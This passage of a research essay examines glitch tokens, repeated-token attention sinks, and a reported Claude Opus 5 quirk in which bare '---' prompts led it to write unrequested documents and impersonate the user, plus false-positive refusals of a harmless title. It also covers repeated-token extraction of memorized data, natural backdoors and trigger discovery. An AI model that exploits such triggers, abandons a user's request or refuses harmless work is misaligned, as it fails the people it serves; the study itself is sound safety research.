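| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the more useful control because it keeps the text the same. Pairs of complete tokens differ from improbable pairs in text as well as byte structure, and their text may be easier to copy. For the last column, Jang and colleagues cut the original text between characters and tokenized each part separately. The resulting sequences are longer and noncanonical, so they didn't appear in the models' ordinary training. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo still copied most of the strings they had failed on. For these models, how the tokens divided the characters mattered more than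 how unusual the sequence was.

EXAONE still failed on half of the strings when they were split at character boundaries, so many of its failures must come from the text itself. Command R did slightly worse with this split. All its pairs contained Hebrew, and 81 of the 100 combined Hebrew with Korean. Jang and colleagues therefore tried 38 Hebrew–Korean pairs in Llama 3.1, where the same split cut the failures from 32 to 20. The languages alone don't explain why Command R did worse, and the cause is unknown.

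The rates apply to strings that Jang and colleagues chose because they were strange, and few users will type one by accident. The selection ensures only that each token ranks in the top half of its vocabulary, a lenient standard for "well-trained". But in three of the models, nearly all the complete tokens of similar rank passed, so insufficient training probably doesn't explain most of those models' failures.

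### One word repeated a thousand times

Repeating a single ordinary word enough times in a prompt can also make a model misbehave. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that repeated tokens could make ChatGPT stop following instructions and reproduce memorized training text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the failure to how a model recognizes the start of a text.

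Their explanation depends on how attention works. At each position $i$, an attention head computes a weighted average

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the token at position $j$, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. A head has to put its weight somewhere even if no earlier token is useful. Trained models tend to put the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Earlier work had found that models need these sinks to write fluently.

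To use the first token this way, the network has to recognize it. In Llama 2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive vector. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that vector by adding very large values to it, and these values attract attention in later layers.

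Now suppose that a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word. In the first layer, all the copies have the same vector $v$, since these models use position to adjust the weights and not the vectors being averaged. If the attention scores that determine the weights all lie between $-B$ and $B$, the total weight on the $k$ earlier tokens is at most

$$\frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B}$$

This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and the average approaches $v$, which is what the head would produce for a single word with nothing before it. Yona and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole network. The last copies in a long run of repeats become indistinguishable from a first token, so the network turns them into attention sinks too.

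Creating these false sinks took about 450 copies in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. To check that the neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero. The unusually large vectors shrank at both the true first token and the repeated words.

They then built a repair that doesn't change the real first token but holds the neuron at its second-token value for all later positions. In their example, a repaired Llama 1 kept repeating "company" as asked. Across five benchmarks and three models, the repair changed scores by less than two points. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five, so the repair may slightly reduce performance.

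In Llama 2, different heads handle different groups of tokens, so two tokens from the same group can disrupt the head that handles them, even without exact repetition. When the input consisted of "Sch" and "Com", with no start-of-text marker, both tokens received very large vectors. A filter for repeated words would not catch this input. Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often such sequences make a model abandon its task.

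Their account also has gaps. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sinks, and the first layer's way of detecting the first token was specific to that model. The sinks can explain why a model stops following the request, but not why it then produces memorized text. In one example, Yona and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the word "as" 50 times, and it produced a description of 3D printing. They found a similar passage on a website in Pythia's training data, but the wording differs, and many websites describe 3D printing in similar terms.

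Here the network has learned a useful shortcut for finding the start of a text, which works as long as the text varies. Glitch tokens have a different cause, since their vectors may have received hardly any training.

### Why strange tokenization usually does little harm

Most unusual arrangements of common tokens cause much less trouble. When Zheng and colleagues split questions in random noncanonical ways, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% of its normal performance, between Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. When they split the text into single characters, Llama kept 79%, Qwen 91% and OLMo 62%. The models that did best on normal text were also the most robust.

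Some of these unseen sequences improved the model's performance. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on ten-digit additions and subtractions from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters also improved its scores for counting letters and describing what a program does.

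These results are compatible with the failures that Jang and colleagues found. A question usually contains enough context for a model to guess a damaged word, but the model can't guess when it has to copy a meaningless string exactly. Zheng and colleagues also based their robustness scores only on splitting tokens into smaller ones, whereas Jang and colleagues searched for awkward pairs.

The robustness seems to come from training a model to answer users. Models without that training, called base models, continue whatever text they receive. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models requests split into single characters, the replies were barely readable, with phrases such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 recognized 90.8% of individual words split in unusual ways, almost as many as the instruction-trained version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably tell an oddly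 split word from a real misspelling. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing would score 50%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the base model and the instruction-trained model both understand the text but treat it as badly spelled. The base model continues in the same style, while the instruction-trained model has learned to write a clean reply anyway. To find out which part of the training mattered, they trained a small Llama base model in several ways and scored each result on how many of its output words were common English words. Normal training on requests and responses gave a score of 0.786. Without a template separating the two, the score fell to 0.070. Keeping the template but filling it with halves of ordinary responses gave only 0.181. The model needed both the template and examples in which a response answers a request.

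An instruction-trained model can therefore handle very odd text as long as it treats the text as a finished message from someone else. In July 2026, some short, ordinary messages seemed to make Claude Opus 5 stop treating them this way.

### Three dashes and an unrequested story

On 24 July, Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. On 27 July, X users began sharing strange replies from the model, and one suggested that a spaced row of dashes made it treat the user's turn as unfinished. Two days later, another post popularized a different version of the prompt, which contained only the words "see the below" followed by a dash.

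According to the LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), the model filled in what the user might have been about to write, such as an informal message, a conversation transcript or an anxious health question. "See the math proof below" led to a proof that wasn't very good. When asked why it had written the text, the model consistently answered that the user had sent it. This answer fits the idea that the model was writing the user's part, though it isn't reliable evidence of what happened inside the network.

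*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports the most systematic tests, with 649 calls through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and 720 through Anthropic's own developer API. The basic message was "---", with no other text and no system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually put before a conversation. Opus 5 often wrote a document when it would have been more sensible to ask what the user wanted. These documents included a short story of 10,601 characters, interview transcripts and technical specifications.

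The results varied enormously. Ten identical calls with "---" produced between 17 and 4,867 tokens, and every reply ended normally. The blogger also tried other short inputs in 72 calls on Bedrock:

| Input | Mean length of reply in tokens | Unrequested documents, according to the blogger |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | yes |
| `----------` | 1,399 | yes |
| `---` | 1,326 | yes |
| `___` | 666 | yes |
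| `===` | 464 | yes |
| `***` | 254 | yes |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, a vertical bar, `...`, `1.` or `>` | 84–223 | no |
| `--` | 96 | no |
| `-` | 91 | no |
| `hi` | 34 | no |

The blogger attributed the pattern to Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which "##" begins a heading and "---" draws a dividing line. The HTML tag "<hr>" draws the same line on web pages, but it had no effect.

Markdown's rules don't match the table exactly. A lone "1." or ">" is also valid Markdown, for an empty list item and an empty quotation, while "===" has no special meaning unless a line of text precedes it. The effective inputs look more like marks that people put between or above parts of a document. Even this pattern is uncertain, because 72 calls allow only about five per input. Replies to one message ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens, so averages of five can't establish that "##" works better than "---",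 or that "\*\*\*" works at all.

Under-trained tokens are an unlikely cause, because rows of dashes and hash signs are common in code and web text. They are unusual only as a user's entire message.

### Continuing the user's text

Some replies began in the middle of a word or with a bare colon. The blogger considered whether hidden text from the software that formats conversations was leaking into the reply, or whether the model was continuing the user's message.

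To tell them apart, the blogger sent "---" and, on the next line, "layout: post". Many websites store articles in files that begin with settings like these. Some replies started with "\_id:", "\_title:" or "\_categories:", which extended the user's last word, "post", to "post\_id", "post\_title" or "post\_categories". Text leaked from a fixed template would not match the user's characters so closely.

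This doesn't rule out a fault in the formatting software, because a model would also continue the user's message if the marker for the end of the turn were missing. Two truncation controls make a general fault less likely, because the effect of the truncation depended on the surrounding text. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", Opus 5 said in all 12 replies that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the truncated text was part of a document, as in "---" followed by "title: The Carto", Opus 5 continued the document, for example with ": The Cartographer's Confession".

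The model also mixed up user and assistant turns within a single reply. In one run, it wrote a message from an imaginary user about making mooncakes for a grandmother, stopped mid-sentence, reasoned about what the user was going to ask, and then gave advice on the dough. About 1% of the collected replies contained markers that should have separated reasoning from the answer.

The documents' subjects were less random than their lengths. Of 160 early replies, 8.75% had "cartograph" in the first line. The blogger then sent unfinished titles such as "# The Cartographer of" and counted how often the model completed them with a word for something absent, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten". It did so in 15 of 24 replies for an archivist, 4 of 24 for a blacksmith and 0 of 24 for a cobbler. For the cartographer, the post gives 12 of 12 in the text and 10 of 12 in the table. The blogger thought the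 model associated a lack of content with people who represent things, such as mapmakers. A simpler explanation, generated by Opus 5, is that such titles are common in literary fiction. The blogger's tests with other kinds of titles didn't support this, but they used only 12 calls per condition.

Luke Nicholls, who studies AI-related delusions, separately encountered the mapmaking theme when he produced several hundred replies with "see the below" and variants of it. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) mentions a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter". Mapmaking is probably a common theme in the model's fiction that became noticeable when the model had nothing else to write about.

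Some users thought the replies contained other people's private messages, which Nicholls considered extremely unlikely. The supposed user messages were full of expressions Claude often uses, such as "load-bearing", and many included details from Nicholls's own life. The chat website stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations, so the details could have come from there. A model trained on many examples of user messages can also write new ones without copying any of them.

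### The effect of a system prompt

Giving the model a clearer description of the situation stopped the effect. The blogger tested "---" on Anthropic's API under several conditions:

| Condition | Replies with a document |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, reasoning switched on | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
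| One line describing Claude in a chat with a user through a messaging interface | 0 of 24 |

In the last prompt, the blogger tells the model that there is a user and that the text is a message, which makes an empty message easier to recognize. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that models needed a clear separation between the two sides of a conversation during training. But they changed how a model was trained, while the blogger changed only its instructions, so the two experiments may not involve the same mechanism.

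The drop from at least 7 of 12 to 0 of 24 is too large to be chance, but 24 calls are too few to show that the effect is gone. If the true rate were 12%, a run of 24 calls would contain no documents about one time in twenty. Most products built on Claude presumably have a longer system prompt than this one. An audit that always includes a system prompt could easily miss the behaviour.

### Refusals for "Maintenance Log 447"

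While testing titles, the blogger found one that Anthropic's API refused every time. It was "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of", which contains nothing obviously dangerous. Changing its parts gave these results:

| Input | Refusals |
|---|---|
| `# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of` | 12 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads` | 7 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log 447:` | 4 of 12 |
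| `# Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of` | 1 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of` | 0 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of` | 0 of 12 |

The blogger concluded that the refusals depended on a combination of the type of log, the number and the noun. The contrast between 12 of 12 and 0 of 12 is far too large to be chance, so removing the number or changing the noun clearly mattered. But the full combination wasn't always necessary, because "Maintenance Log 447:" was refused four times without any cartographer. The blogger doesn't report trying a number other than 447, so perhaps any number would do. The table includes only one other profession and one other type of log.

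It is also unclear whether the model itself was refusing. The API reported a refusal even when the model had begun to write. In some cases it counted 45 to 70 tokens of output but showed only a "#", and one reply broke off at "Here's a complete c". A separate program that monitors the output and stops it would produce this pattern. Refusals ended 10.7% of the 720 API calls, nearly all of them with unfinished documents.

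Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also reports that Opus 5 refuses harmless requests less often than most recent models. Other Claude models have had trouble with false alarms. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how classifiers screened prompts for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to a weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that one researcher saw a Fable classifier react in sessions where the only user input was "Hello". The sessions ran in Claude Code, a programming tool that adds its own instructions, so the greeting may not have been the cause.

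If a classifier stopped the Opus 5 replies, it may have reacted to the words of the title. Or the title may have led the model to write a maintenance log that the classifier wrongly flagged as dangerous. In the second case, changing "Cartographer" to "Blacksmith" would stop the refusals by changing the hidden log. The blogger could have distinguished the two cases by putting the same title into an ordinary request, such as asking how many words it contains. Until someone runs such a test, the table is good evidence that the whole service reacts to a strange combination of ordinary words, but weak evidence that Opus 5 itself learned to refuse it.

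### How reliable the reports are

Claude Opus 5 ran most of the blogger's experiment on itself and drafted the analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the statistics, and its review led the blogger to drop two findings. The blogger published the scripts, the raw replies and a list of withdrawn claims, so others can check the work. Still, many conditions had only 12 calls, and some had four. The blogger tried many inputs and followed up the most surprising results, which makes small differences between conditions hard to trust.

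The central finding appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, and readers of the LessWrong post reproduced it independently. One reader got the unusual behaviour in about 70% of attempts with a modified prompt. Another got it almost every time through OpenRouter with reasoning switched off.

Other readers had trouble reproducing the behaviour. One failed in more than 30 attempts on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, with the memory feature off, then succeeded through the API. Another succeeded only after replacing the dash with a different kind. A third compared accounts at the same subscription level and found that some never showed the behaviour, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled them differently. The website's system prompt may partly explain the difference between the website and the API, but it doesn't explain why some website users succeeded.

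Nicholls had memory switched on and still got the effect, though the first attempt produced only a reply saying that nothing had arrived. The published replies make the effect look more dramatic than it was, because the LessWrong post links to the most interesting results, which its author said were not representative. Many of the replies that readers shared dealt with mental illness or attempts to get around safety rules, but readers of an AI safety forum are more likely to post those than mundane replies such as recipes.

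The system card's executive summary and table of contents do not suggest that Anthropic expected this behaviour. Anthropic compared the model with and without the claude.ai system prompt, but the summary gives results only for harmful requests, which the model handled better with the prompt. A test of harmful requests might not include a message of only three dashes.

Anthropic had not publicly explained the behaviour when Nicholls wrote the essay in early August. Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, and a reader on LessWrong reported that it had stopped working on claude.ai. Anthropic may have fixed it there, but neither report shows whether the company changed the model, the system prompt or something else.

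Other models also showed the behaviour. Nicholls found that Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, still responded to the prompts after 2 August, and a LessWrong reader reported triggering it in Fable through the API. None of these accounts covers later models, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's subsequent training removed the behaviour.

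## What glitch tokens show about conditional behaviour that nobody planted

An untrained token, a character split between two tokens and a lone row of dashes cause trouble in different ways. What they share is that a model's behaviour on normal text gave no warning of its behaviour on them. Such cases suggest a general argument:

1. Researchers work out a description of a model from its behaviour on normal text, and check the description on more normal text.
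2. Some inputs outside that range produce very different behaviour.
3. Nobody put that behaviour there.
4. So a description that fits normal text well doesn't rule out other unplanted conditionals that nobody has found yet.

The description can be as simple as "the chatbot repeats a short string when asked" or as detailed as a map of the network's internal features. The conclusion only limits what a good fit can prove. It leaves open how many other conditional behaviours exist, and whether training taught the model a rule for these inputs or merely failed to teach it anything about them. There is less evidence for the stronger conclusion that ordinary training teaches models specific responses that only rare inputs bring out, and that evidence comes from only some of the cases.

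### Earlier versions of the argument

A LessWrong reader came close to making this argument in a later review of the first glitch-token post. The reviewer agreed that the failures seem unsurprising once you understand the mechanism, but suspected that this was only hindsight, and wondered what else might seem bizarre beforehand and obvious afterwards.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training reduces a model's average error, so a model can do well on average and "still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs". Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that someone designs to get round a model's safety training, and they don't use glitch tokens to make the point.

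The closest unplanted equivalent of a planted backdoor was reported before glitch tokens were, in classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. In 2022 Tao, Wang and colleagues hypothesised in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* that "backdoors widely exist in normally trained models". They define a natural backdoor as a fixed change to inputs that makes a model misclassify most of them, although people would still classify them correctly and nobody tampered with the model's training. They searched 56 models from the internet for natural equivalents of known types of planted backdoor and found 315, with at least one in every model.

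One of the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the word "tomatoes" could flip its classification of 90% of the test reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard image classifier put about 94% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong category. Tao and colleagues traced natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. That may explain the effect of "tomatoes", since people who write about films often mention the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

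These results support the idea that a model can learn a trigger from clean data, but they apply only partly to language models that write text. A review classifier has only two possible answers, so anything that shifts it strongly away from the right one produces the other. "Tomatoes" is also a common word, and a user could easily include it in a review by accident. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) extends the idea to models that analyse program code, but notes that research on natural backdoors in such models is still limited.

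### How far testing can reach

If a trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that at least one of $n$ random test prompts contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

when $np$ is small. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion prompts, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A tester would need about three billion prompts for a 95% chance.

The same calculation shows the limits of a clean test result. If a million random tests turn up no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts could still fail 3,000 times. The estimate also assumes that people use the model the way the testers do, and glitch tokens and jailbreaks undermine that assumption.

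Testers can search systematically instead of sampling. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try every combination at 1,000 tests per second:

| Length of trigger | Possible inputs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,256 | about 2 minutes |
| Two tokens | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | about 190 days |
| Three tokens | $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ | about 67,000 years |

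Rumbelow and Watkins could test all 50,257 tokens of GPT-3's vocabulary because they were looking for single-token triggers. Even that search was not exhaustive, since a token can cause different behaviour in different prompts. The best-known reply to " petertodd" came only when Watkins demanded an answer "immediately!". The results of one search also may not carry over to another model with the same vocabulary, as Li and colleagues found with two versions of Llama 2.

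Three-token triggers are realistic. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), researchers planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. One made the model answer in French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". Even if a tester knew that the words came from a list of 10,000, there would be $10^{12}$ ordered triples to try, which would take about 32 years at the same speed. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes trying random prompts on three versions of DeepSeek-V3 that the trading firm Jane Street had backdoored for a public puzzle. The post lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

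These figures assume a blind search. A tester who knows the mechanism can try far fewer inputs. Incomplete tokens make up about 1% of a vocabulary, so a tester interested in characters split between two tokens needs to try about 1.6 million pairs instead of 16 billion, which would take less than half an hour. A trigger that consists of a topic is also easier to hit than an exact sequence, because many different prompts contain it. The arithmetic shows that random testing can miss a short trigger, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training creates such triggers.

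### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton asked whether one could estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in random samples. An event much rarer than $1/n$ will usually not appear in $n$ samples, so the estimate is zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random prompts, such as English words or Python code. For each, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ prompts, about 4.3 billion, to find out how often each token came out as the top prediction. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and tested whether cheaper methods could recover those probabilities from $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536. (At the bottom of that range, the "true" value itself depends on only about four occurrences.)

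One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the target token. It draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that favours the target, then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution of prompts, $M(x)$ is the model's top prediction, and the last factor is 1 when that prediction is $t$ and 0 otherwise. If a prompt is 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, a success on it is weighted by 1/10,000.

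The other approach estimates the probability of the target token without finding a prompt that produces it. It records the network's final internal vectors for ordinary prompts and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, assuming the two are independent, so $n$ real vectors yield $n^2$ artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial vectors that would make the model output the target. With 65,536 runs, the method can estimate probabilities below one in a billion.

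Searching for prompts and recombining vectors both beat random sampling, and searching gave the better estimates. A search that adjusted each position in the prompt separately did best in the smaller models, while one that allowed for interactions between tokens did better in the larger ones. Wu and Hilton expect larger models to have more behaviour that depends on such interactions, which would make those models harder to check one token at a time.

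In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that a prompt search often finds nothing for the rarest targets and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu also found that recombining vectors tends to overestimate probabilities, because the two parts are not independent.

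Their alternative estimates the rare event's probability in stages. It starts with a population of typical internal vectors and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the top prediction. It discards the low scorers, copies the rest, varies the copies slightly, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so nine rounds in which a tenth survive give $10^{-9}$. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A method that overestimates may be the better choice for someone trying to rule out a disaster.

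Either study could miss a glitch token, because the prompts mostly follow how often tokens occur in real text, and an unused token has almost no chance of appearing. Even a perfectly accurate estimate for those prompts could miss everything the token does. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. But if that distribution were uniform over all three-token inputs in Llama 3's vocabulary, each input would have a probability of about $4.7 \times 10^{-16}$, two million times smaller than the smallest probability they tested.

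The tester also has to specify the output in advance. A single token is easy to specify, but nobody would have thought to look for "distribute", which is harmless in most replies. Wu and Hilton say the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions, and suggest that another model could judge whether an output counts.

Estimating how likely a behaviour is may sometimes be easier than finding the input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the function as random still gives the probability of that output immediately. A good method of this kind could show that a trigger exists without identifying it. So far, these methods have worked only on single-token outputs from very small models.

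### What interpretability tools reveal about rare inputs

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few "features":

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

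No published study seems to have applied sparse autoencoders to glitch tokens, but the way researchers train these autoencoders suggests that one could fit normal text extremely well and still describe a glitch token's vector badly. Training reduces the average error of the approximation over ordinary text. If a token occurs once in a billion tokens and the autoencoder's error on it is a thousand times the usual error, the average error rises by only one part in a million.

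According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), the most common tokens in GPT-2 each get their own feature, while less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. An untrained token has no learned meaning to determine which feature it shares, so it might activate whatever features happen to lie near its vector. Those features could still show what the model treats the token as meaning. If ChatGPT's " SolidGoldMagikarp" had activated features for words like "distribute", their labels would have correctly described how the model treated the string, even though the string doesn't mean that.

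Features for rare pieces of text also seem less dependable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders that started from different random values. Features that did not reappear were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that did. They included short word fragments and "brittle substrings", and automatic labels were less accurate for them. However, 0.18% is about two tokens in a thousand, far more than an under-trained token would account for, so this is only weak evidence about much rarer inputs.

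Simpler measurements, such as the attention weights that Zhang and colleagues recorded, pick out glitch tokens, but only after someone supplies the token. They can flag an odd input during use, but they don't help a tester choose which of $10^{15}$ inputs to try.

In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the unknown trigger of a known response. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt concerned a certain topic. One refused to discuss fruit, another responded only to fruit and winter sports together, and a third responded to astrology in prophetic language. The models gave the fixed reply on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of prompts without it.

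The researchers then used ordinary prompts to calculate which internal changes would make the fixed reply more likely, and looked for autoencoder features that matched those changes. This method found the triggers in all three models. Tim Hua had chosen the astrology model's trigger, and Andrew Qin found it knowing only the reply.

The method failed in more realistic cases. The team trained a model on invented documents warning that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried and failed to recover "peanuts" from the banana warning. The team also tested an association that the original Llama model had learned by itself, looking for the concept that led to the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The method produced a feature related to Mars in only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated ones. This failure matters most for unplanted conditionals, because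 nobody had added the association to the model for the experiment. The researchers couldn't recover the trigger reliably even though they already knew both the trigger and the response.

### Undefined behaviour or learned rules?

A sceptic could say that an untrained vector doesn't trigger a behaviour at all. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that a model "doesn't know what to do" with such a token. If so, training didn't select for the reply, just as a programmer doesn't choose what a program outputs when its specification doesn't cover the input.

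The LessWrong post *Nokens: a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* proposes a direct test of whether glitch tokens carry learned content, but reports no results. A researcher would make artificial tokens, called "nokens", by choosing random points in the embedding space, then feed many of them to a model and classify the outputs. If nokens produced the same mixture of evasions, insults and unrelated words as real glitch tokens, there would be no reason to think the real ones carry learned content. If the real ones produced themes that nokens hardly ever did, the case for learned content would be stronger.

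The objection succeeds against the stronger conclusion for tokens that training never touched, because they don't show that training taught the model anything about the string. They still support the modest conclusion, because a user can type the string and get a reply that a description based on normal text would not predict. A user can't type a noken, which only someone with access to the model's internals can insert.

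Developers can eliminate this source of strange behaviour by removing untrained tokens from the vocabulary or training them properly. The 2023 SolidGoldMagikarp case is therefore weak evidence about a model whose tokens were all well trained. Any argument about such a model has to draw on cases involving similarly trained tokens.

### Incoherent output

Most glitch tokens make models produce evasions, wrong words or nonsense, none of which appears to serve a purpose. Conditional behaviour that nobody planted could therefore be only a reliability problem.

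Strange input can also produce coherent output. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, report that meaningless token sequences that nobody implanted, and that would almost never appear in normal text, can elicit coherent unwanted replies from four safety-trained models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) found that some strings that people can't read have meaning for language models, and that this meaning transfers between models. Arbitrary reactions to noise should differ between models, so the transfer suggests that the models learned something in common about such strings.

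A coherent reply is evidence of a purpose only if the same purpose also appears in other replies, including ones where the easiest continuation would be something else. The later layers of a language model have learned to write fluent text, so they may turn even a random vector into a grammatical sentence. "You are a banana" is coherent in that sense. Claude Opus 5's short stories after "---" were coherent too, and nothing suggests that they served an aim.

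### Are such inputs easy to find?

Developers can find many under-trained tokens by checking the lengths of their embeddings. This works because those tokens got little training. The check could miss conditional behaviour that training created, because that behaviour could depend on tokens with normal embeddings.

The simplest check looks for tokens with small norms, and it misses some problem tokens. The Chinese spam phrases in OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, have large norms. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), which looks for groups of related words in a model's output weights, found objectionable groups in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Unlike under-trained tokens, these groups left a strong pattern in the weights, which suggests that they appeared often in training. Someone looking only for signs of missing training would not find them.

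Glitch tokens are easy to find, which also limits what one can infer from them. Researchers know only about the conditional behaviours they could find, so any others are probably harder to find. The known cases therefore don't show whether harder ones exist.

### Do the triggers resemble the ones that matter?

One objection in the noken post's own list is that failures on glitch tokens may be unrelated to the failures likely in practice, in which case fixing the glitch-token failures wouldn't reduce the others. The post notes that researchers could test this by training a model to behave well on nokens and checking whether its behaviour on normal text improved.

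Qin and colleagues chose not to study arbitrary strings for a related reason. They consider a trigger like "the prompt ends in abc123" less interesting for safety than one with meaning, such as the year being 2028 or the model detecting that it is unsupervised, because a model might learn to respond to a meaningful trigger without anyone intending it. An arbitrary string usually becomes a trigger only if an attacker plants it.

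This is a fair criticism of glitch tokens as models of dangerous behaviour. It also shows that an input can be rare in tests without being rare in use. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is rare in both, but evidence that the year is 2028 would be rare in tests run in 2026 and everywhere two years later. Wu and Hilton list this kind of change as a main reason to care about behaviour that never appears during training. A conditional triggered by such evidence could be missing from every test and still affect most users. Glitch tokens show that testing can miss a conditional, but their triggers are too unusual to show how often such a miss would matter.

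### Which cases support the stronger conclusion

The cases fall into three groups according to what training did:

| Group | Examples | What training did |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | the vanished embeddings in OLMoE, probably " SolidGoldMagikarp" | taught the model nothing about the token as input |
| Narrowly learned | " gmaxwell", some spam phrases in GPT-4o | connected the token with the few contexts where it appeared |
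| Arrangement-dependent | characters split between tokens, one word repeated many times, "---" in Opus 5 | trained the tokens, but rarely or never in this arrangement |

All of these support the modest conclusion. The untrained tokens give no support to the stronger one, for the reasons above.

The narrowly learned tokens are the best evidence that models can acquire conditional behaviour nobody planted. Nobody intended to teach GPT-3 about " gmaxwell", or GPT-4o mini to connect a Japanese username with baseball, and normal use would rarely reveal these associations. "Tomatoes" is a similar case in a classifier, and Tao and colleagues measured its effect across thousands of reviews.

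Yet most of what the language models learned this way was true, or at least reasonable given the text. Bitcoin, for example, is the right association for " gmaxwell". Oddly, a model could make this association and still fail to repeat the name, but that failure is a missing ability, not an extra rule. The best evidence for the stronger conclusion therefore shows that training attached content to rare inputs, but doesn't show that it produced a new kind of behaviour. The villains and gods that GPT-3 connected with " petertodd" might have been a more striking example, but nobody can now establish where they came from.

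Failures that depend on how tokens are arranged have different causes. A model that misreads a character split between two tokens hasn't learned how to combine them. The failure on repeated words is a side effect of something the model did learn in training, a shortcut for recognizing the start of a text. This failure may be a better guide than any glitch token to what remains undiscovered in well-trained models, because even a perfect vocabulary wouldn't prevent it.

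Opus 5 comes closest to having learned to respond to a particular condition with elaborate behaviour. It may have learned to continue documents and then done so when asking a question would have made more sense. Anthropic had not published an explanation as of early August 2026, so training's role is a guess.

### Comparison with planted backdoors

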